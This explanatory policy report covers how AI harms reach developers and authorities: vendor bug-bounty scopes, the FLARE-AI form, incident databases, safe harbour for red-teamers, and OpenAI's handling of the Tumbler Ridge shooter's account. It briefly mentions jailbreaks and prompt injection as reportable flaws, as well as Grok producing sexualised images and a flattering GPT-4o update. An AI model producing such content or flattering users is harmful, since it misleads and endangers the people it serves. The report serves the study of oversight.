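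A company can legitimately object to automated collection, which may expose users' data or overload its systems. But X had also refused AlgorithmWatch's formal request for data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included denying researchers access to public data. X may send researchers a standard refusal when they request data, and may sue them if they collect it themselves.

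Such a lawsuit can be expensive to defend even if the company loses. Media Matters, another American watchdog that X has sued, says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). An appeals court allowed X to keep suing it in Ireland and Singapore as well. CCDH published its Grok research despite the risk, but a small women's organisation without lawyers might decide not to count the images.

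Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), sued to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work on online safety, but a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026, according to CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026).

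## Reporting forms and incident databases: where researchers and the public send AI flaws

Outside groups could count Grok's images because X displayed them publicly. A wrong answer in a private chat is not visible to outsiders, so the developer may learn of it only if someone reports it. People who find such a flaw can report it through a form on the website of the developer or a security organisation, or submit it to a public database of AI incidents. The forms grew out of software security, and many exclude harms that involve no attacker. The databases accept reports of almost any kind of harm, but they rely heavily on news coverage, and companies rarely respond to them.

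### What AI borrowed from software security

Software companies have spent about three decades learning to handle reports from outsiders. Usually, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to release a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The delay makes it harder for attackers to exploit the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry. When a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that companies release fixes much faster when outsiders disclose flaws.

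AI companies have copied this system only in part. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% had a bug bounty, 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI. Among companies that build the underlying models, just 8% had no channel.

The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded six kinds of problem, as of August 2025.

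| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure answers | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Policies usually cover problems that resemble a security breach or threaten the company's own property. They almost always exclude hallucinations, such as a wrong medicine dose. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that vendors concentrate on technical attacks, while most public incidents concern harmful content.

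Vendors gave several reasons for these exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five, including Meta, said such problems cannot be reproduced consistently, and two, including OpenAI, said they cannot be fixed directly. Some of this is fair, since a bounty that paid for every false statement would soon run out of money, and a company may take such reports through another channel, as Google does for abuse of its AI products. But the vendors are assuming that a genuine flaw can be reproduced on demand and fixed with a patch.

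Many AI flaws appear only some of the time. If all nine Kenyan clinics put their forty questions to the chatbot in Swahili, they collected 360 answers, and the eleven dangerous doses make up 3% of them. A reviewer asking random questions from the list would need to ask 23 for an even chance of seeing a dangerous dose, and 97 for a 95% chance.

Organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 tested a method that suits such flaws better. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a document stating a model's purpose, then prepared statistically valid reports of where it fell short. An independent panel settled disputes. The clinics' 360 answers would fit this format well. The panel resembles the third party that the United Nations commentary on Principle 31 recommends for complaints that need a ruling. However, the method was a pilot at a single event.

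On 25 March 2026, OpenAI widened what it accepts by announcing a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the programme covers design flaws that could lead to material harm and concentrates on products that act on a user's behalf. Reports about users getting access beyond their permissions still go to the older security bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

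The clinics might qualify for the new programme. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes a rule allowing OpenAI to reward other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tenfold overdose is a direct path to harm. The second condition is harder to meet, because no single step fixes a model's weak Swahili. The clinics would do better to report one medicine and propose one remedy, such as a check on its infant doses, though the report would then omit the wider pattern.

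### Twelve reporting systems and their five problems

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems, mostly as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belong to AI developers: one each to Anthropic and Google, and two to OpenAI. The others belong to security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations. The study identifies five recurring problems:

- **Finding the right form.** AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT than about the developers' own routes.
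- **Scope.** Each system has its own rules and categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its reward programme and sends reports about content elsewhere. More than one OpenAI form may cover the same problem.
- **Information.** The shortest form (7 fields) is OpenAI's security form, and the longest (53) comes from the American research organisation MITRE. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, which recipients need to know to set priorities.
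- **Sharing.** Eight of the twelve have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. Yet there is little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- **Illegal material.** Sending proof that a tool makes child sexual abuse images can itself be a crime. Only the AI Incident Database's form gave reporters guidance on this.

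Five of the twelve reporting channels accept only security problems, including three of the four forms run by AI developers. The fourth, OpenAI's general form for reporting content, accepts safety incidents, but it does not allow anonymous reports and has no process for sharing reports with others or making them public. Anthropic's security form allows anonymous reports and has processes for both sharing and publishing them. A nurse reporting a wrong dose through OpenAI's form therefore has fewer options than a hacker reporting a security hole through Anthropic's, although she has a patient's privacy to protect and, unlike many hackers, no professional interest in being credited.

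The three systems that allow anonymity are Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's. But a developer cannot ask an anonymous reporter for the exact wording of a question or tell them about a fix. A form can solve most of this problem by making contact details optional and explaining why they help.

### FLARE-AI, from the opening questions to delivery

The survey team built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that aims to solve these problems by sending one report to several organisations at once. The 49 experts they consulted between June and August 2025 came from 32 organisations, mostly North American or European. Fourteen were academics, all at American universities, and nine came from AI developers. Others came from security bodies, incident databases and bounty platforms. The group included an expert from the child safety organisation Thorn, but nobody from a helpline or community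 group in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

The consultation made the form easier to use for people without technical training. The revised form defines technical terms, includes an "unknown" option for the model, and has separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society. Academics had asked for separate ratings because a fault such as flattery may look trivial in one conversation but become serious across millions of conversations.

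The form has eight steps, and the first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which later questions appear and whether the form classifies the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

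The form requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier does not have to be a name. In total, the form has up to 30 fields.

In the last step, the reporter can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The form automatically suggests some recipients, such as the developer of a model named in the report. It then delivers the report through the recipients' software or official email addresses. By default the system keeps no copy, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

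#### The Swahili warning in two forms

Suppose the Kenyan clinics enter their findings in FLARE-AI. No child has taken the wrong dose, no attacker is involved and there is no abuse material, so the staff answer no to all three questions and the form classifies the report as a hazard. They select the chatbot, mark the impact as physical harm and describe the pattern in both languages. They can enter their counts in an optional field for statistical evidence. They attach screenshots after removing patients' details, and send the report to the developer and to an incident database.

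The form would also accept their forecast about the text-message service for rural mothers, because a hazard can be reported before anyone is harmed. But if the mother used another firm's app and nobody knows which model it runs on, the staff must select "unknown", and the form cannot suggest a developer. Language could also be an obstacle, because Longpre and colleagues do not discuss translating the form.

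A developer would probably reject the same findings if the clinics submitted them through a security-only form. People filling in such forms often have to say what an attacker did, what access the attack requires and whether it exposes data or disables the system. The clinics could not answer any of these questions. A reviewer following the form's rules would classify the report as hallucination and close it as out of scope. Unless the reviewer forwarded it to a safety team, nobody who can change the model would see the evidence.

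FLARE-AI makes it easier to deliver a warning, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more or faster fixes. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. Their comments improved the form, but they were skilled reporters, and the sessions did not track what was decided about their reports. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

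Making reports easier to send could also lengthen review queues. If each report goes to five recipients, five teams have to review it. Some researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meaning.

### How incident databases collect and label cases

Incident databases record what has gone wrong so that companies, researchers and governments can learn from it, much as aviation authorities learn from crash reports. Unlike aviation authorities, which send investigators to examine the wreckage, AI incident databases mostly gather what others have published.

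Anyone can submit to two widely used incident databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AI Incident Database takes published reports through a web form, and that editors check each report and group it with others about the same event. The database covers alleged harms and near misses, and records who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. The AIAAIC Repository's labels include the system's purpose, the ethical issues, the consequences and any responses, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

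The OECD's monitor draws on news from around the world in close to real time and groups articles about the same event, which produces far more entries than the other two databases have. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates and reports without actual harm from all three collections, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of these, and the other two databases the remaining 2,872.

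The monitor's entry on Grok, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, shows how the labelling works. A short summary, marked as AI-generated, gives the dates, the product and the scale. A second AI-generated passage, followed by the labels, explains that this counts as an incident and not a hazard because the system's use had directly led to harm.

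| Label | Value in the Grok entry |
|---|---|
| AI principles | Respect of human rights; safety |
| Industry | Media, social platforms and marketing |
| Affected stakeholders | Children; other |
| Harm types | Human or fundamental rights; psychological |
| System task | Content generation |

The entry is useful but not entirely reliable. Its summary refers to about three million "non-consensual sexualized images", but that total matches CCDH's estimate, which covered sexualised images whether or not the person had consented. The labels include children but not women, who were the main targets, so someone searching by affected group could easily miss the case. According to the summary, restrictions came only after public outcry, but it omits the coalition that had warned regulators the previous August. No label records whether anyone told xAI or what it replied.

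### News coverage and the cases it leaves out

The AI Incident Database depends on published reports, so journalists' choices about what to cover affect what it contains. Richards and colleagues point out that the media prefer surprising or controversial failures, and that only a small fraction of reported cases reach the database, almost all through articles in English. A few people connected with the database have submitted hundreds of reports each, so their interests also shape it. The researchers suspect those interests partly explain its many entries on ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that American police use.

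The Kenyan clinics would therefore have to get their findings published before they could expect an entry in the database. The database includes near misses, but these rarely make the news. A Nairobi newspaper might report that a chatbot's wrong dose had poisoned a child, but it is less likely to cover a table of wrong doses that a nurse caught in time.

Allmendinger and colleagues likewise warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The OECD's wider news search should reduce this bias, but it cannot find a harm that no outlet has covered. Automated analysis can also introduce errors. Popchanovska and colleagues used an AI model to extract companies' responses from articles in all three databases, then had a second model check a sample. The second model rated 87% of the extracted statements as faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in non-English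 articles.

Some entries do come from other regions. Allmendinger and colleagues discuss one from November 2024, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. But the victims were news organisations, which are unusually well placed to publicise harm to themselves. The number of entries from a country is therefore a poor guide to how much harm AI causes there. A country with no entries may have few AI users, few reporters who cover technology or few articles in English.

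### Company responses to listed incidents

An entry in a public incident database does not necessarily mean that the company has received a warning. In their survey, Longpre and colleagues found no process at the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC for passing reports to affected companies or governments. They did find one at the OECD, but they were assessing a reporting framework that a few governments use to share information among themselves, not the OECD's public monitor.

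Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged official responses and encouraged developers to explain what went wrong. Three studies measure responses to listed incidents, each using a different definition of "response".

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Official responses among reports that editors had tagged as responses | 5 of 163 reports (3%) |
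| Popchanovska and colleagues | Entries whose article mentioned a response by anyone, including courts and regulators | 6,893 of 9,705 entries (71%) |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Incidents that a company itself reported in its US securities filings | 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) |

The first study comes closest to measuring whether developers answer. The 163 tagged reports concerned 48 of the 962 incidents then in the database. Most of the reports described reactions by victims, campaigners or politicians, or a spokesperson's reply to a journalist. Only five were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that made racist remarks on Twitter in 2016, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. In these responses, the companies said they intended to improve, but did not explain what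 they had learned or would do differently. The count may be low because it depends on volunteers finding and tagging each response.

The 71% in the second study is much less encouraging than it looks, because it includes lawsuits, fines, promises and advice to users, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone did what they had announced. They used only the first article linked to each entry, so they missed later responses, and the news rarely covers repairs inside a company. Only 288 of about 24,000 labels were for avoidance and denial, but this is weak evidence that companies seldom ignore harm, because the label applied only when an article reported a denial, refusal, delay or silence.

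The third study examines what companies tell investors in their securities filings. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the event. The share was 98% for harms to society at large, such as the loss of traffic to Turkish news sites. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose harm mainly when it threatens to cost them money. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

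These figures don't measure how often developers reply to people who send warnings. CCDH tested that on a small scale with OpenAI's form. The figures do suggest that a public entry alone puts little pressure on a company. Allmendinger and colleagues describe companies that did act, such as Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot My AI, but they attribute the changes to regulators, courts or the press. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users. When the victim was an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month.

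A database entry can still help a local group. The clinics could search for earlier dosing errors and show the developer that theirs is not an isolated case. They could also use an entry to interest a regulator, or a journalist in the country where the developer is based.

Governments could collect reports without waiting for news coverage. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe that civil society does most of the monitoring of AI systems after release, but has limited capacity and little access to companies' data. They suggest that governments explore an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm, along with mandatory reporting by companies. An ombudsman could take a nurse's account in her own language and ask the developer for an answer, but without legal powers it would depend on the developer's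 willingness to respond.

### Legal protection for people who test in good faith

Testers sometimes have to break a company's rules to produce a warning, for example by posing as a child, as CCDH did, or by talking a model out of its safeguards. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that none of seven leading developers had policies that comprehensively protected outside testers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so testers risked bans or legal action, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Yet many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

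Fear of these penalties can deter research. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at the companies. Some developers give researchers permission to test their products, but they choose which researchers get it. Groups without contacts at these companies, including most groups in the countries with the least testing, are unlikely to be chosen.

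The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one in March 2024, and the Stanford brief urged policymakers in February 2025 to make it a top priority. Security researchers gained something similar in 2022, when the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the main American anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear how far that policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for harmful advice.

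A researcher and a criminal may type the same request, so companies reasonably worry that someone caught trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards. Safe harbours therefore set conditions, such as avoiding harm to others and using the results mainly to improve safety. Someone still has to judge whether a tester met those conditions, and a company embarrassed by the findings is poorly suited to do so.

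HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for Anthropic and many other companies, published standard terms for AI research in January. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to exempt testers from some of its terms of service, and to support them if someone else makes a claim over research the company authorised. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. It lists earlier proposals that its terms follow, including the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

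HackerOne turns on its older protection for security research by default in new programmes, but companies must choose to add the new one for AI research. The announcement named no company that had done so. The promise not to sue covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so it would not protect clinics that tested another firm's messaging service built on the same model. It also doesn't widen the list of problems a company accepts, so a developer that made the promise could still close the clinics' report as out of scope.

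Earlier figures suggest that protection was uncommon before these terms appeared. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI problems and in 18% of the rest. Many vendors had no policy at all, so only roughly one in five of the 264 vendors offered safe harbour. The developers of the best-known models are more likely than most to offer it, but a clause written for people who break into computers may not help someone who asks a chatbot about suicide.

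The Kenyan clinics might manage without a safe harbour, because asking a chatbot forty medical questions doesn't bypass any safeguards. Groups that test for self-harm advice or sexual images of real people need one much more. But a company can waive only its own claims. It cannot permit someone to create or possess child sexual abuse images, and the Justice Department's policy does not bind prosecutors in Nairobi or Jakarta. Testers also most need protection from companies inclined to sue their critics, as X sued CCDH, and those companies have little reason to promise it voluntarily.

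## Tumbler Ridge: when a company holds a warning and must decide whom to tell

In June 2025 OpenAI's own monitoring, not civil society, flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who was describing gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The case shows in unusual detail how an AI developer triages and escalates warnings, and it has led politicians and civil society groups to demand legal duties for such companies.

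### From the ban to the shooting

The user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the company decided against it. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its report. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had banned the account in June 2025 and had considered referring it to the police.

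She had a second account. OpenAI has systems meant to catch people who return after a ban, but it says it found this account only after her name became public. So the ban may not have kept her off ChatGPT, and it alerted nobody who could have checked on her.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and apparently shot herself (Q107, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*). The Standard reports that 27 people were injured.

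OpenAI happened to have a meeting with British Columbia officials the next day. The provincial government says the company did not mention the account at the meeting, and asked a day later for a contact at the national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The employees at the meeting may not have known about the account. But the request suggests that OpenAI had no established contact at the RCMP, so if managers had chosen to refer the account in June, staff might first have had to find out whom to call.

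### The standard for calling the police

In 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI concluded that the messages did not meet this standard. That was defensible on a literal reading, since the attack was more than seven months away. But a standard that requires harm to be imminent works badly when someone spends months moving towards violence.

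Canadian ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February and called the meeting "disappointing". Two days later the company wrote that if it discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes that OpenAI's policy statement a few days later did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

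That statement, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes how a conversation can now lead to a police referral. Software scans for signs of danger. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages in context, considers any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal against a ban, but the statement mentions no appeal against a referral.

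OpenAI's new criteria still use the words "imminent" and "credible". The main difference is that reviewers can now see such a risk even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI judged that the new criteria would have caught this user, but it already knew what she had done. If it is right, reviewers must now interpret "imminent" quite loosely. A fairer test would mix her messages with those of many users who never hurt anyone, then record whether reviewers referred her and how many of the others they referred.

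### A small team and an internal dispute

OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that "a small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. A woman it calls Sarah compared the work to reading people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's April statement doesn't give the number of reviewers or how long they take, so it is hard to judge how far behind they are. Delay matters especially under this policy because a threat that was imminent when the user typed it may be over by the time anyone reads it.

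Employees read the Tumbler Ridge messages in June, more than seven months before the attack, so a backlog does not explain the decision. They disagreed about what the messages meant, and hiring more reviewers would not have settled that disagreement. In April, OpenAI had also overruled the staff who were uneasy about its flattering GPT-4o update.

The dispute extended beyond one account. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had raised alarms inside the company about failures to alert the police when users described plans for real violence (Wells, *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*). Employees who disagree with a policy are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the report does not show what most of the staff thought.

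### Two hundred referrals and a farmer in Brazil

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the revised criteria made.

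OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The farmer was accused of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

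The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for something he would never have done. ChatGPT's replies could help a court decide, since a threat a user volunteers differs from one that emerges in a role-play the chatbot encouraged. The man's detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter whose results it was announcing.

OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country. There is very little other evidence about what happens to referrals outside North America.

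### Lawsuits in California, voluntary promises in Canada

British Columbia hired law firms in Canada and the United States in July 2026 (Hitchins' *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel* (2026)). In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). British Columbia itself sued in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026)). By 27 November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over the shooting, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with Caio Machado, a Harvard research fellow who works with the civil society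 organisation The Future Society.

The province's claim is plausible but very hard to prove. After a call in June, the police would have had to identify the user, find legal grounds to act and take steps that still had an effect in February. But a call would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, and the police could have compared the messages with anything they already knew about her.

The plaintiffs allege that company leaders overruled staff who recommended a call. They contrast this with how OpenAI responded when its own employees were threatened: it locked down its offices and alerted the San Francisco police. The comparison is damaging if the two threats were equally serious. But a threat against a known office is easier to recognise as credible than violent scenes with no stated target, and Machado accepts that the circumstances differed.

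Access to OpenAI's evidence has also caused conflict. The company says it gave the user's chat logs to the RCMP in response to a legal request. It refused to share them with the province, which obtained them only by suing. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, is examining how OpenAI handled personal information, and the company is challenging the commissioner's order to produce documents.

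The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). Canada still had no binding AI law as of late November, according to CIVICUS Lens, and OpenAI's promises to report more users to the police were voluntary. Machado objects that the company can change its threshold again at any time, that no independent body can review its decisions, and that its promises do not bind its competitors.

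Machado proposes that a legal duty to report include a clear threshold, human review, and trained threat assessors for ambiguous cases, with a direct route to the police when danger is imminent. Companies would have to tell users when they might share a conversation, and people wrongly reported could seek redress. Such a duty could also affect what companies look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, for example, that the law already required OpenAI to look for child exploitation material.

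### Lives saved and false alarms

With a lower threshold, a company would refer more dangerous people, but also many more people who are not dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a company's reviewers look closely at 10,000 accounts in three months, and ten belong to people who will attack someone.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 200 | 2,000 |
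| Future attackers among them | 4 | 7 |
| People referred who would have hurt nobody | 196 | 1,993 |
| Police time, at ten hours per referral | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

The lower threshold leads to 1,800 more referrals, which include three more attackers, or 600 referrals for each attacker. Handling 600 referrals takes 6,000 hours of police time, about a year's work for three officers. This looks worthwhile when compared with eight deaths and 27 injuries, assuming the police recognise and stop every attacker they hear about. If they stop only one in ten, preventing each attack takes 6,000 extra referrals and a year's work by about thirty officers. OpenAI's total of 200 referrals does not help to choose between these cases, because it does not show how many threats the company missed or how many people it reported wrongly.

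Police forces may also lack the staff to review the extra reports. If companies send many weak reports about chatbot users, police could miss the few urgent ones, as American officers believe already happens with tips about online child exploitation.

Referrals can also harm people who would have hurt nobody. OpenAI defended its 2025 policy partly by arguing that a visit from the police can be distressing. That argument is sound, even though the company has its own reasons to prefer fewer referrals, which take staff time and may frighten users away. Machado notes that someone who writes about violence may be working on a novel or describing a fear. Software may also flag some groups more than others. Studies have found that some systems for detecting hate speech disproportionately mark African American English as offensive.

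A low threshold could also discourage people in crisis from asking for help. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they are afraid to tell a person. If they expect the police to be told, they may tell nobody, and then neither ChatGPT nor anyone else could direct them to treatment. This effect is plausible but would be difficult to measure, because the conversations would never take place.

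The harm a mistaken referral can do varies greatly between countries. Where the police torture suspects or punish dissent, it could be far worse than a distressing visit. Reviewers are also more likely to make mistakes in languages and places they know poorly. One Trusted Partner reported posts to Meta in which "kiss" meant "kill", and a reviewer who did not know this usage would miss a real threat. Reviewers could also mistake an unfamiliar joke or song lyric for a threat. A single worldwide threshold for referral, whether high or low, would therefore be hard to defend.

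### Schools, clinics and crisis lines

Much of the argument about thresholds leaves out the options OpenAI has between calling the police and telling nobody. Many of the 1,800 extra people in the example might benefit from a conversation with a counsellor or nurse, which would do less damage than a call to the police if the warning proved false.

OpenAI already alerts some people other than the police, such as parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the adult might need support. Neither arrangement suits a case like Tumbler Ridge well. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to name someone to be told about it, and relatives may be in danger, as the user's mother and half-brother were.

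Crisis lines currently have a more limited role. ChatGPT gives suicidal users a helpline number but leaves them to call. OpenAI could instead ask users whether they want a counsellor to contact them, which would preserve their choice. Passing on a conversation without consent would be riskier for a helpline, because people call partly on the understanding that what they say will stay private.

A school may know that a pupil has threatened classmates, lost a friend or stopped attending, none of which appears in a chat log. This information would help distinguish a fantasy from a plan. But OpenAI may not know which school a user attends or whether they have left, and a false alarm could make the people a teenager sees every day think of them as dangerous. A clinic is stricter about confidentiality, but can do little about someone who has never been a patient.

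The threat assessors in Machado's proposal could avoid some of these problems if they worked locally. A regional team might include a psychologist, someone from the school system and a police officer. Companies would send it cases they find worrying but not imminent, and it could ask the school or clinic what they know without showing them the chats. Governments would have to fund these teams, define what they may see and give companies an up-to-date contact for each region. There is little published evidence on whether this would work for warnings from chatbot conversations, and many poorer countries have few specialists to staff the teams.

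Local bodies could also send warnings to OpenAI. A teacher who sees a pupil's disturbing exchange with ChatGPT can call the police or use the same reporting routes as any other user. If the school had a verified contact at OpenAI, it could ask the company to preserve the conversation and look for other accounts. The company would have to check who was asking, since an abusive parent or former partner might pose as a school to find out what someone had told the chatbot. It could reduce that risk by accepting information from the school without revealing anything about the user.

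## Laws that require companies to receive, escalate or report warnings

Developers offer most warning channels voluntarily, but legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to replace some of these practices with legal duties. The new AI laws mostly require companies to report harm to a government after it happens. They contain far fewer rules about how companies must treat the people who first noticed the harm.

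### Four separate duties

A law can require a company to do four things with a warning:

- Accept it, by giving people a working way to send it.
- Answer it, by confirming receipt and later explaining the decision.
- Act on it, by investigating, removing content or repairing the product.
- Tell an authority, such as a regulator, an emergency office or the police.

These four duties are separate, though people often confuse them because a good response includes them all. If a nurse's warning revealed a reportable incident, a developer could report it properly to a regulator and never reply to the nurse. The DSA's rules on notices cover accepting and answering, but only for illegal content on hosting services.

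The table shows which duties the main laws place on companies.

| Law | Accept | Answer | Act | Tell an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | Yes, after a serious incident | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | No | Yes, against systemic risks | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, a means of contact | Only certain employees | As the company's own safety framework promises | Yes |
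| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, a means of contact | No | As the company's own safety framework promises | Yes |
| US Take It Down Act | Yes | No | Yes, within 48 hours | No |

The table omits Articles 85 and 90 of the AI Act and the UK's super-complaints because they let outsiders or experts bring a problem to a regulator but place no direct duty on the company.

### Article 73 and its delay

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must report any incident in which the system leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Reports go to national market surveillance authorities or to the EU's AI Office, according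 to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

Providers must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Freshfields. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An outsider's warning can start this period if it is how the provider learns of the incident.

The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, the Commission's draft guidance requires the provider to inform the authorities before making any change to the system during the investigation that could affect later analysis. This would be valuable for chatbots, since a routine update can erase evidence of a fault. Authorities can order measures such as a recall within seven days of the report.

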